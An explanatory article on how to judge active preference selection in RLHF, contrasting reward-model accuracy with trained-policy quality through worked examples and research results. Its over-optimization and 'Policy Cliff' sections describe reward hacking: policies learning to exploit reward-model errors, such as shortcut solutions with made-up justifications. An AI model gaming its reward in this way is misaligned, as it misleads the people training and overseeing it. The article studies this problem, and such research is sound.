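# Reward-model accuracy versus policy quality as the measure of active preference selection

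## What active selection is and how its success is measured

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a way of training an AI system on people's comparisons instead of on a hand-written goal. A person looks at two answers from a chatbot, or two short clips of a simulated robot, and picks the better one. Many such choices serve to train a reward model, which gives any answer or clip a score. A further round of training then pushes the system itself, the policy, towards behaviour that scores well. (The word "policy" covers robot controllers and language models alike.)

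Comparisons are the expensive part of preference learning because someone has to read or watch both items, and each choice carries at most one bit of information (Zhou and Biyik, 2026, *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*). Active selection is meant to reduce the number of comparisons needed. An algorithm estimates how useful a label would be for each unlabelled comparison, and people label only the ones with the highest estimates. The baseline is random selection, which draws the same number of comparisons uniformly from the same pool.

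One can compare active selection with random selection by how well the reward model predicts new preferences or by how good the resulting policy is. The two measures may give different results, so whether active selection beats random selection depends on which one is used.

### One label, from pool to policy

A language model usually trains first on good example answers, a stage called supervised fine-tuning. It then writes several answers to each of thousands of prompts, such as "Why is the sky blue?" Any two answers to the same prompt form a possible comparison, and all of these pairs make up the pool.

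An acquisition function, a formula that scores unlabelled pairs, ranks one pair of sky answers highest. An annotator reads both and prefers the second. The prompt, the preferred answer and the rejected answer go into the dataset, and the reward model trains on it again. This changes the acquisition scores, so a different pair comes up next. The loop repeats until it has used up the label budget, the number of comparisons the project can afford. Then the policy trains against the reward model, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started, and somebody evaluates the trained policy.

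Real set-ups vary this in several ways. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues worked with Atari games and simulated robots. Their annotators compared clips of one to two seconds and took about three to five seconds per comparison. Policy training, clip selection and reward-model training all ran at the same time, so the clips kept coming from the policy as it learned (such data is "on-policy"). Zhou and Biyik instead start from a fixed pool of 150,000 pairs of recorded robot behaviour, from which the algorithm may pick 60. In *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026), by Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues, thirty language models write the candidate answers, and one of them also serves as the judge, replacing the human annotator. In production, developers usually keep updating the preference data and the reward model, according to the textbook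 *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

To learn from a label, the reward model needs some link between scores and choices. The standard one is the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from the statistics of paired comparisons. If $r(x,y)$ is the reward of response $y$ to prompt $x$, then the probability that an annotator prefers $y_1$ to $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x,y_1)}}{e^{r(x,y_1)} + e^{r(x,y_2)}} = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big),$$

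where $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$. Only the difference matters. If the two sky answers score 1 and 2, the second wins with probability 0.73, and scores of 101 and 102 would give the same number. For robot clips, the reward of a clip is the sum of the rewards at its time steps.

Training adjusts the reward model to maximise the average logarithm of the probabilities it gives to the choices people made. In the example, the annotator's choice had probability 0.73, so the label contributes log 0.73, or −0.31. If the annotator had picked the first answer, the contribution would have been −1.31, and the push on the two scores would have been about 2.7 times as strong. A surprising label therefore moves the reward model more than an expected one, which is roughly why it might help to seek labels whose outcome is uncertain.

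A label records which answer the annotator preferred, but not by how much. It can also be wrong, so Christiano and colleagues assumed in their model a 10% chance that the annotator answers at random.

### Three acquisition functions

Most acquisition functions need an estimate of what the reward model has not yet learned. A common way to get one is to train an ensemble of reward models on the same labels, each from a different random starting point. The models make similar predictions where the labels are sufficient to determine the answer, so disagreement between them suggests that more labels are needed.

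**Ensemble disagreement** scores a pair of responses by how evenly the models split over which is better. If a fraction $p$ of the models ranks the first response higher, the pair scores $p(1-p)$, the variance of the vote, which reaches its maximum of 0.25 at an even split. Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) use this form in *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, following Christiano and colleagues. With five models, a 5–0 vote scores 0, a 4–1 vote scores 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, and a 3–2 vote scores 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24, so the annotator gets the 3–2 pair first.

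**Predictive entropy** averages the predicted probabilities instead of counting votes. The pair's score is the entropy of that average, a measure of uncertainty that is 1 bit for a coin toss and 0 for a certain outcome.

**Information gain** is the same entropy minus the average entropy of the individual models' predictions. This difference measures the uncertainty that comes from disagreement among the models. It equals how much the label should, on average, reduce uncertainty about the reward model's parameters.

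These can rank pairs quite differently. Here are three invented pairs and an ensemble of four models:

| Pair | Probability that the first response wins, by model | Disagreement | Predictive entropy (bits) | Information gain (bits) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.52, 0.52, 0.52, 0.52 | 0 | 1.00 | 0 |
| B | 0.52, 0.52, 0.48, 0.48 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.95, 0.95, 0.05, 0.05 | 0.25 | 1.00 | 0.71 |

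Every model gives the two answers in pair A about equal probability, so a label would mostly record an arbitrary choice by the annotator, yet predictive entropy rates this pair as highly as the others. Pair B gets the maximum disagreement score even though the models' predictions differ by only four percentage points. Only information gain scores pair C above the other two. In that pair, two models are confident of one answer and two of the other, so a single label would be strong evidence against half the ensemble.

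(The names are not entirely stable across the literature. Oh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Random Is Hard to Beat*, also select by "entropy", but they mean the entropy of the text that the policy generates for a prompt. Among the prompts with the highest entropy they then take the pairs with the largest predicted reward gap. Disagreement and predictive entropy would mostly pass over such pairs, because the predicted winner is clear.)

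All three formulas in the table value a label by how much the reward model would learn from it. None includes a term for how that learning would affect the policy.

### Where to measure success

The cheapest place to measure is right after reward-model training. Held-out accuracy is the share of unseen labelled comparisons that the reward model orders correctly. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) defines it more formally, for a prompt $x$ and a distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over pairs of responses, as the probability that

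$$\operatorname{sign}\big(r(x,y) - r(x,y')\big) = \operatorname{sign}\big(r_G(x,y) - r_G(x,y')\big)$$

for a pair $(y,y')$ drawn from $\mathcal{D}$, where $r_G$ is the true reward. In practice human or judge labels stand in for $r_G$.

Computing accuracy takes one scoring pass and no policy training, but it requires test labels, which the label budget usually leaves out. Zhou and Biyik evaluate on 3,000 test comparisons, fifty times as many as their algorithm may select for training. They can do this because a program generates the labels from a known reward. With paid annotators, evaluating on that many comparisons would make little sense unless a suitable test set already existed.

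Accuracy doesn't measure how serious a mistake is. Swapping two nearly equal answers lowers accuracy as much as ranking a dangerous answer above a good one. Accuracy also depends on the evaluation distribution $\mathcal{D}$, so a reward model can do well on one collection of pairs and badly on another.

Held-out log-likelihood uses the same test comparisons as accuracy and takes no more work to compute. It is the average log-probability that the reward model gives to the unseen labels, so it also depends on how well the model's confidence matches how often it is right. Suppose two reward models each order nine of ten test pairs correctly, which gives both an accuracy of 90%. If the first gives its predicted winner a probability of 0.9 every time, its log-likelihood is −0.33. If the second gives 0.999 every time, its log-likelihood is −0.69, about the same as a model that answers 0.5 to everything.

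Multiplying every reward by ten changes the log-likelihood but leaves every ranking the same. A policy trained only to maximise total reward would behave the same either way, although with a drift penalty the scale matters because it sets the penalty's relative weight. A gain in log-likelihood therefore may not improve the policy. Some studies report these scores at the final budget, while others average them over all budgets as the area under the learning curve.

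Best-of-N falls between testing the reward model and testing a policy. A fixed policy writes N responses to each prompt, the reward model picks the one it scores highest, and the pick is graded against an independent standard, for instance by checking a mathematical answer. Generating and grading the responses takes the most work, but it is done once, and any number of reward models can then re-rank the same responses. Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025), in *RewardBench 2*, did this for 113 reward models with 16 stored responses per prompt. They used 17 reward models for full training with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm for language models.

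In best-of-N, the reward model only chooses among ordinary outputs of a fixed policy, whereas policy training can move towards responses that the starting policy would almost never write. Increasing N makes best-of-N somewhat more like training. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Liu, Shi and Sun, 2026) notes that a larger sample is more likely to contain an excellent response, but also more likely to contain one that exploits an error in the reward model.

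The remaining option is to train the policy and measure how good it is. Games and simulated robots usually have a true return, the total reward under the benchmark's own formula, which researchers hide during training and use for evaluation. Language models have no such formula for general helpfulness, so researchers usually use benchmark scores and the win rate, which is how often a judge prefers the policy's response to a reference response. In Oh and colleagues' experiments, the reference response comes from the model from which training started.

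Policy quality is the measure closest to what people want, and the most expensive. Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, call a full training run the gold standard but "prohibitively expensive". Policy training is also noisy, so each selection method needs more than one run. Zhou and Biyik train each policy for a million steps and repeat the training with five random seeds. Having people judge the final policies adds further expense.

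Policy quality is also an incomplete measure. A win rate reflects only the qualities the judge evaluates, so Oh and colleagues add seven standard benchmarks to catch policies that win comparisons but lose general ability. A disappointing policy also does not show whether the labels were poor or the training algorithm made poor use of good ones. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) describes accuracy as the more direct test of whether preference learning worked, but the goal is a good policy, which often does not require a perfectly accurate reward model.

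### Training without a reward model

Direct preference optimization (DPO) removes the middle of the pipeline. It starts from the usual training objective for the policy $\pi$, which is to maximise expected reward minus $\beta$ times the policy's divergence from a reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$. The best policy under that objective has a known form: $\pi^*(y \mid x)$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. One can solve this for the reward:

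$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \text{a term that depends only on } x.$$

Bradley–Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the extra term cancels. Writing $y^+$ for the preferred response and $y^-$ for the rejected one, the probability of the label becomes

$$\sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi(y^- \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right),$$

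and DPO trains the policy to make the observed labels as probable as possible. The language model's own probabilities do the job of the reward model.

When active selection is used with DPO, the selected labels train the policy directly, and there is no separate reward model whose accuracy could explain the result. Policy quality then measures the quality of the selected data, or at least its quality for DPO training.

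One can still train a reward model on the same labels and test it separately, as Melikidze and colleagues do. But that reward model doesn't influence the DPO policy, so the policy can't exploit its errors. If a selection method improves the reward model's accuracy but not the policy's quality, or the reverse, the cause must be a difference in what the two kinds of training need from the data.

### Four possible outcomes

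With one measure for the reward model and one for the policy, a comparison between active and random selection can come out in four ways:

- Active selection wins on both measures. The extra computation has saved labels, and the saving reaches the policy.
- It wins on neither. Perhaps random labels were already good enough, or perhaps the acquisition function picked the wrong pairs. The two scores alone can't tell these apart.
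- It wins only on accuracy (or log-likelihood). The reward model has learned distinctions that made no difference to the trained policy.
- It wins only on policy quality. One way this could happen is that the labels corrected the reward model on the kind of behaviour the policy went on to produce, while the test comparisons came from somewhere else.

A study that measures only reward-model accuracy can't show whether a selection method that improves accuracy also improves the policy, and it would find no benefit from a method that improves only the policy.

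## Why a more accurate reward model need not train a better policy

A reward model can become more accurate on held-out pairs without training a better policy. Held-out accuracy measures only how often the model ranks the two responses in each test pair correctly. It counts every error equally, although some do more harm than others. It also ignores how far apart the scores are, which matters because policy training uses the scores themselves. Training applies those scores to the policy's own responses, which over many updates shift towards ones the test set did not contain. If the reward model overrates some of those, the policy learns to produce them.

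The effect of the score gaps is the easiest to check by hand.

### One training step

Suppose a policy has only three possible responses to a prompt, and two reward models, P and Q, score them like this:

| Response | True reward | Probability under the policy | Score from P | Score from Q |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.2 |
| b | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0 |
| c | 1 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 1 |

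P orders all three pairs correctly. Q puts a above b, so it gets two of the three right.

Policy-gradient methods, which include PPO, favour responses that score above the policy's current average and suppress the rest. In the simplest case each response $y$ has one adjustable number, its logit, and a step with learning rate $\eta$ changes that number by $\eta\,\pi(y)\,(r(y)-V)$, where $V$ is the policy's average score. For a small step, the average true reward then changes by

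$$\eta \sum_y \pi(y)^2\,\big(r(y)-V\big)\big(r_G(y)-V_G\big),$$

where $V_G = 0.25$ is the average true reward before the step. The average score is 0.005 under P and 0.22 under Q. In thousandths of $\eta$, the three responses contribute:

| Response | With P | With Q |
| --- | --- | --- |
| a | 0.4500 | 1.80 |
| b | 0.1125 | −4.95 |
| c | 0.1125 | 5.85 |
| Total | 0.675 | 2.70 |

Q raises the true reward four times as fast as P. Q's wrong score for b cancels most of the progress from c, but P's gaps are so small that its step hardly moves the policy.

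P is slower than Q only because its scores are so small. Multiplying them by 50 turns them into the true rewards and makes P's step 12.5 times as large as Q's. Dividing each model's scores by their standard deviation under the policy, which is one way to normalize them, makes P about ten times as fast as Q. Even without normalization, P may not be slower, because the common optimizer Adam is insensitive to the scale of the loss, as Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) point out in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*.

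### Reward variance

Rescaling doesn't always help. Add a fourth response, d, which the policy almost never writes, and let P correctly score it highest, at 1. P's scores now run from 0 to 1 and its ranking is still perfect, but a, b and c remain almost tied. The size of the step depends on how far apart the scores are among the responses that the policy actually produces. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* measures this by the reward variance,

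$$\operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot \mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big],$$

which in the three-response example is 0.000045 for P and 0.076 for Q.

The paper proves a lower bound on the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a given amount. This minimum time is proportional to the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so cutting the variance by a factor of 1,000 makes it ten times as long. The bound applies to increases in the true reward as well as the learned one. A second theorem covers policies with a separate logit for every response, as in the worked step. For any such starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model that makes training arbitrarily slow. There is also a reward model that ranks nearly every pair wrongly but trains the policy quickly, because it scores one good response far above all the others.

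The experiments used an existing reward model, ArmoRM, as the true reward. The researchers trained five reward models on comparisons labeled by ArmoRM. These models differed in the share of prompts (0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%) for which the policy about to be trained had written both responses. A sixth model was ArmoRM with the gaps between its scores shrunk, which kept it perfectly accurate but gave its scores little variance. After normalizing all the scores to the same scale, the researchers used each reward model to train a language model of 2.8 billion parameters in three separate runs.

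The squeezed model had a reward variance of 0.111, compared with 0.314 to 0.630 for the other five, and it raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. For the first couple of passes through the data, training on one of the learned reward models worked better than training on ArmoRM's own scores, whose variance was 0.256. But with longer training on a learned model, the true reward levelled off sooner and could fall.

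After one pass, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses. The average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. The negative correlation with accuracy may not hold in general, because there were only a few reward models and one had been built to separate accuracy from usefulness.

Accuracy still matters. In a further experiment with four public reward models, RM-Gemma-2B had the highest variance for every policy, and training with it raised its own scores the most. But it was inaccurate, and the true reward didn't rise correspondingly. The best reward model also differed between starting policies, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for all policies.

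The five learned models differed only in their training comparisons, as reward models do in a fair test of active selection. The choice of comparisons doubled the reward variance.

### Errors that do little harm

In the worked step, the push on a response is its probability times the difference between its score and the average. In *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) use this formula to sort a reward model's errors by their effect on training.

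A response that scores below the policy's average generally loses probability whether its score is slightly or much too low, so the error usually makes little difference unless the response was in fact the best one. Errors on responses that the policy almost never writes also have little effect for a while. The theorem behind this covers a limited training time, and the response probability below which an error is negligible shrinks exponentially as that time grows.

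Some reward-model errors even help training. Suppose the best response has reward 1 and probability 0.01, a mediocre one has reward 0.8 and probability 0.30, and the rest are bad, with reward −1. The average reward is −0.44, so the push on the best response is 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.0144 and the push on the mediocre one is 0.30 × 1.24 = 0.372, about 26 times as strong. If the best response is rare enough, the policy first learns to give the mediocre one almost every time. Nearly all its samples are then the same, so the reward variance is close to zero and training stalls. Shang and colleagues prove that this delay can be arbitrarily long. A reward model that wrongly gives the mediocre response a reward of −1 avoids the delay.

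They saw something similar with a real language model, Qwen3-1.7B, which had to satisfy two constraints in every answer (for example, that the answer must start with a verb). When each satisfied constraint earned half the reward, the policy could end up learning only the easier one, whereas it could learn both if it was rewarded only for satisfying both. This happened when one constraint was much easier at the start. When the two were about equally easy, both schemes tended to work.

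Shang and colleagues turned the theory into a measure called harm-aware accuracy. For a pair with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, it counts the reward model as correct if

$$r(x,y^-) < \max\big\{r(x,y^+),\ \bar V(x)\big\},$$

where $\bar V(x)$ is the policy's estimated average score on the prompt. In other words, it forgives a wrong ordering when the rejected response scores below average anyway. Q's mistake in the worked step qualifies: Q gives response a 0.2, just under the average of 0.22. So Q's harm-aware accuracy is 100%, the same as P's, although its wrong score for b cost a good deal of progress in that step. The measure is clearly still rough.

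To test it, they trained four small language models with 13 reward models each, repeating every run three times. Harm-aware accuracy usually predicted the gain in true reward better than ordinary accuracy did, and picking the reward model that scored highest on it usually came closer to the best choice. Even so, the correlations stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving less weight to pairs that the policy was unlikely to write didn't consistently help, so errors on rare responses are probably not the main reason accuracy predicts the gain so poorly in this setting.

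*The Policy Cliff* (Xu, 2025) shows why a reward model's errors can matter even when two responses are nearly tied. A small change in the rewards changes the best achievable total reward only slightly, but it can change which behaviour is best, and so change the optimal policy abruptly. Suppose the reward covers only the final answer to a maths problem, and two solutions reach that answer, one by valid reasoning and the other by a shortcut with a made-up justification. A tiny difference in score then decides which solution the policy learns. The two resulting policies are almost equally good by the learned reward, even though someone reading the reasoning would judge one to be worse.

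Xu proves that rewarding some randomness in the policy removes the jumps but sacrifices some optimality. A drift penalty has a similar effect. In the formula from which DPO starts, changing the gap between two responses' scores by $\delta$ multiplies the odds between them by $e^{\delta/\beta}$. With $\beta = 0.05$, a shift of 0.02 multiplies the odds by about 1.5, which is noticeable but not a jump.

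If the labels chosen by active selection mostly correct harmless errors, it can win on accuracy alone.

### Responses the test set did not contain

Suppose a reward model is right about everything except one worthless kind of response, which it scores above all others, and the starting policy writes this kind once in 10,000 responses. If the test pairs come from that policy, only about 2 in 10,000 of them include such a response, so accuracy is at least 99.98%. A test set of 3,000 pairs would more likely than not include none. Best-of-16 sampling from the starting policy would rarely go wrong either, because the chance that 16 responses include one is 0.16%. But a policy trained against this reward model for long enough, with no penalty for drifting from the starting policy, would end up writing nothing else.

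This fits Shang and colleagues' result that errors on rare responses are harmless, because that result holds only while training is short enough for those responses to stay rare.

Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2024) proved a general version in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measured regret, the difference in true reward between the best possible policy and the trained one. A low enough expected error on the data guarantees low regret, but how low the error must be depends on the data. For any fixed level of error, however small, there are realistic data distributions on which a reward model with that error can lead to a policy with high regret. Similar problems remain with a drift penalty. These are worst-case results, so they don't show how often a reward model with low error leads to high regret.

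Whether a more accurate reward model trains a better policy depends largely on coverage, meaning whether the labelled comparisons include the kinds of response that training will make common. *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) cites a theorem along these lines by Zhu and colleagues (2023). A policy trained on the ordinary best-fitting reward model can fail where one trained on a deliberately pessimistic version succeeds, as long as the data meet a coverage condition. Active selection can improve or worsen coverage because it determines which comparisons are labelled. A test set can detect this effect only if it includes the kinds of response that training will make common.

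### Over-optimization

Training a policy against a reward model makes high-scoring responses more likely, including those that the reward model overrates. The learned reward then keeps rising while the true reward levels off or falls, which researchers call over-optimization or reward hacking.

Gao and colleagues made the classic measurements in 2022. Their true reward was a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which labelled 100,000 comparisons. They trained smaller reward models on 90% of these and optimized against them, either by PPO or by best-of-N. To measure how far a policy had moved, they used the square root of its Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence from the starting policy, $d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$. The gain in true reward followed

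$$R_{\text{best-of-}N}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d), \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are constants that depend on the reward model and the method (this $\beta$ has nothing to do with the one in DPO). The best-of-N curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ with a gain of $\alpha^2/4\beta$, so a reward model with half the $\beta$ can take the policy twice as far and gain twice as much. The researchers settled on this formula using data up to N = 1,000 and then tested it successfully up to N = 60,000.

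For PPO, the same $\alpha$ fit reward models of every size, and only $\beta$ varied with size. So a large and a small reward model can be almost equally good for light training but differ a lot when training goes further.

The KL divergence of best-of-N from the original policy is $\log N - (N-1)/N$, or about 1.8 for N = 16 and 10 for N = 60,000. If a policy moves all its probability onto a response that it used to write once in 10,000 times, the divergence is $\log 10{,}000$, or about 9.2. A best-of-16 test therefore stays much too close to the original policy for the rare error in the last example to dominate.

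Training without a separate reward model doesn't avoid over-optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) fitted Gao and colleagues' formula for reinforcement learning to DPO-type methods, using GPT-4 win rates in place of the true reward. The formula fitted well, with half the error of a quadratic curve. Correcting for answer length didn't reduce the over-optimization and may have made it worse.

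Gao and colleagues also varied the number of comparisons. With fewer than about 2,000, their reward models did little better than chance, and the policies improved little as a result. Above that number, more data led to higher true reward and less over-optimization, but they found no simple formula for the effect.

Aouad and colleagues supply one. In their model the achievable gain grows roughly as

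$$\sqrt{\min\{\log M,\ K\}},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence that training allows. They checked it with a 70-billion-parameter reward model as the source of labels and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it explained 97–99% of the variation.

Under this formula, going from 1,000 comparisons to 2,000 raises $\sqrt{\log M}$ by only about 5%, and extra comparisons add nothing if $K$ is the smaller of the two terms. At a fixed label budget, a selection method that halves the number of labels needed might therefore improve the policy too little to detect above the noise between training runs. However, the theorem assumes that nobody uses information about the rewards to choose the pairs. Active selection violates this assumption, unlike random selection, because its choices depend on earlier labels. The theorem therefore doesn't limit what active selection can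 achieve.

### How well accuracy predicts the policy in practice

Malik and colleagues made the largest comparison of reward models with the policies they train. Their benchmark, RewardBench 2, mostly requires the reward model to pick the one correct response out of four, so guessing scores 25%. Across 113 reward models, the benchmark score had a correlation of 0.87 with best-of-16 performance. This agrees with the theory in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, which notes that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for best-of-N, because best-of-N uses only how the reward model ranks the responses.

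PPO gave a different picture. All the runs started from the same policy, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on the evaluation tasks.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nine from the policy's own lineage, with matching training prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three deliberately weak ones from the same lineage | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
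| Two from the same lineage, with other training prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The benchmark identifies bad reward models. But among the nine good ones, a 19-point difference in benchmark score had no visible effect on the policy. The correlation was about −0.26, which means little with only nine models. The three models with the highest benchmark scores also performed best in best-of-16 sampling, but they barely improved the policy with PPO, and weakening the drift penalty didn't close the gap.

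Tulu 3 and Llama 3.1 8B Instruct share a base model and differ only in their later training. Malik and colleagues don't establish why this difference in lineage matters so much. The good best-of-16 results suggest that the Llama-based reward models judged the starting policy's responses well, so the problem probably came from the responses that PPO moved towards.

Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *R-Align*, report a sharper contrast between two reward models that write out their reasons before choosing a response. Qwen3-14B and RRM-32B scored almost the same on three benchmarks (74.1% and 74.7%, 87.9% and 88.5%, and 65.2% and 65.1%). Each then trained the same 8-billion-parameter policy in the same way. The learned reward rose steadily in both runs, but the policy's average score on independent benchmarks rose from 53.9 to 59.1 with Qwen3-14B and collapsed with RRM-32B.

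Lai and colleagues trace this to correct choices made for bad reasons. In their example, a user says that a presentation went terribly, and one answer is sympathetic while the other is cold. The reward model prefers the sympathetic answer, but its written reason is that the answer has bullet points. The choice counts as correct, but a policy trained on such judgments learns to write bullet points. On the three benchmarks, 59%, 37% and 62% of RRM-32B's correct choices came with reasons that didn't match a reference explanation, compared with 40%, 20% and 37% for Qwen3-14B.

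Across Lai and colleagues' reward models, accuracy had a correlation of only 0.22 to 0.38 with the quality of the trained policy. The correlation was 0.92 to 0.96 for the share of choices that were correct and had reasons matching the reference explanations. Both results need some caution because there were few reward models. On the first benchmark, most of their accuracies lay between 73% and 76%, and a weak correlation is expected over such a narrow range. Another reason for caution is that Gemini 3 Pro both wrote the reference explanations and judged the matches, although Lai and colleagues checked its judgments against people's.

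One of their comparisons is close to the active-selection question because it keeps the reward model's size and starting point the same. Training an 8-billion-parameter reward model to get more labels right raised its accuracy on RewardBench 2 pairs from 82.7% to 89.2%. The policy trained with it scored 57.6, slightly below the 58.1 reached with the untrained reward model. When the training also required matching reasons, accuracy was about the same (89.8%) but the policy reached 59.7.

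Policy quality can also change in ways that preference tests don't cover. Wang, Lee and colleagues (2025) found in *Nemotron-Cascade* that RLHF made their models' answers less wordy, which improved the models' reasoning. A test of how well the reward model predicts people's preferences would not have measured that benefit.

Most of this evidence compares reward models that differ in base model, training data or training method. A test of active selection keeps almost all of that fixed and changes only which comparisons are labelled, so accuracy may be a better guide than these correlations suggest. Gao and colleagues found weak evidence for this with held-out loss, the negative of held-out log-likelihood. Reward models with the same loss performed about equally well under best-of-1,000 sampling, whatever combination of model size and data produced it. But all their comparisons came from one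 source. In *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, reward models that differed only in the source of their comparisons trained noticeably different policies. Active selection falls somewhere between these two cases, since it draws from the same pool as random selection but selects a different mix of comparisons.

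## Which comparisons the accuracy is measured on

For the same reward models, the mix of comparisons in the test set can determine whether active or random selection gives higher measured accuracy.

Suppose reward model A trains on randomly selected labels and reward model B on the same number of actively selected ones. Some test pairs have a wide quality gap (a correct answer against a wrong one), and others are close (two correct answers, one slightly clearer). With invented accuracies for the two kinds of pair, the totals come out like this:

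| Test pairs | Model A (random labels) | Model B (active labels) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Wide pairs only | 90% | 84% |
| Close pairs only | 60% | 70% |
| 80% wide, 20% close | 84.0% | 81.2% |
| 20% wide, 80% close | 66.0% | 72.8% |

A is more accurate on the mostly wide test set and B on the mostly close one. They tie when 62.5% of the pairs are wide. Both results are correct because they describe accuracy on different sets of pairs.

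Which mix is relevant depends on what the policy will produce. If the starting policy gets many prompts right only some of the time, two of its answers will often differ widely in quality. As training removes the bad answers, the remaining ones become more alike and close pairs take over. So A might be the better guide early in training and B later on. (This order isn't certain. If the policy starts to exploit an error in the reward model, wide pairs come back, with an ordinary answer on one side and an exploit on the other.)

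Even with the right mix of comparisons, accuracy can favour the wrong model. Suppose that choosing the worse of two responses loses 1 unit of true reward when the gap is wide and 0.1 when it is close. On the mostly close mix, A loses 0.2 × 0.10 × 1 + 0.8 × 0.40 × 0.1 = 0.052 units per prompt, and B loses 0.056. B loses more reward despite making fewer mistakes because more of its mistakes are on wide gaps.

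### Four sources of test pairs

The simplest test set is a random part of the selection pool, set aside before selection starts. It measures how well the reward model would predict the labels of the comparisons that were not selected. Zhao and Jun (2026), in *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning*, use such a split of Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue, and redraw it for each of 50 runs. A random split is a fair sample of the pool, but other models may have written the pool's responses years earlier, so high accuracy may not carry over to responses from the policy about to be trained.

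Pairs from another dataset test whether the reward model works on other prompts and other writers' responses. But a fall in accuracy is hard to interpret because the annotators have usually changed too. The reward model may generalize poorly to unfamiliar text, or the new annotators may have different preferences.

On-policy pairs test whether the reward model correctly ranks the policy's current responses, which is what matters most for the next update. They are also the hardest to collect, because the responses change as the policy changes and each new set needs new labels.

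A cheaper alternative to human labelling is to generate many responses with a fixed model and have a strong existing reward model label them. In *Reviving The Classics*, Shen, Sun and Ton (2025) did this with 2,000 held-out prompts and 500 responses to each, far too many for people to judge. They compared eight selection methods by best-of-500 and by Spearman's rank correlation, which measures how well the reward model's ranking of the 500 responses matches the labelling model's ranking. Unlike accuracy, the correlation depends on the square of each response's displacement in the ranking, so swapping the best and worst responses lowers it far more than swapping two neighbours.

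D-optimality did best on both measures. This classical rule picks the batch of comparisons expected to most reduce the overall uncertainty about the reward model's final-layer weights. But these responses came from fixed models. The formula from the previous section gives best-of-500 a KL divergence of only about 5.2, so the test leaves out much of what longer policy training could reach.

A public benchmark lets researchers compare their reward model with others, but the benchmark's makers decide the mix of comparisons. Melikidze and colleagues, for example, score their model on RewardBench 2. *Difficulty-Based Preference Data Selection by DPO Implicit Reward Gap* (2025) trains reward models on a selected 10% of the data and reports accuracy on the four parts of the original RewardBench (chat, hard chat, safety and reasoning) and their average. Each part counts for a quarter of that average,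 whatever share of such prompts the policy will receive. A selection method that neglects safety comparisons would therefore lose points even if the policy were only going to solve maths problems.

### Why the selected pairs make a poor test set

Holding out some of the actively selected labels for testing avoids paying for new ones, but the test is biased because the acquisition function selected those pairs for being unusual.

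Suppose that 80% of the pairs in the pool are wide, but 80% of the actively selected pairs are close. If models A and B are each tested on held-out labels selected the same way as their training labels, A scores 84.0% and B scores 72.8%. Active selection then looks much worse, although B trails by only 2.8 points when both models are tested on the pool. If both are tested on the actively selected pairs, B leads by 6.8 points.

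Weighting can sometimes correct this. Here wide pairs are four times too rare among the selected labels and close pairs four times too common, so weights of 4 and ¼ restore the pool's mix. In general, this works only if every pair had a known, positive chance of selection. Many acquisition functions just take the pairs with the highest scores, which leaves the other pairs with no chance of selection, and weighting cannot correct for their absence.

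The bias can be large. Zhao and Jun's practical method keeps a confidence interval for each pair's reward gap and scores the pair by

$$\text{half-width of the interval} - |\text{estimated gap}|.$$

The score is positive only while the interval includes zero, meaning it is still unclear which response is better. Once that is clear, the method stops selecting that pair, even if the size of the gap remains very uncertain.

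Suppose there are 100 unrelated pairs, 99 with a gap of 1 and one with a gap of 0.1, and annotators may answer differently each time. The number of labels needed to determine a pair's winner is roughly proportional to one over the gap squared. A rule based only on interval width spreads its labels almost evenly, so it needs about 100 × 100 = 10,000 labels to settle the hardest pair. Zhao and Jun's method needs about 100 + 100 = 200 (both figures omit constants and logarithms), which is far fewer if the goal is to order every pair correctly. But about half of the 200 labels go to one pair that makes up 1% of the pool, and that pair would also make up about half of a test set drawn from those labels.

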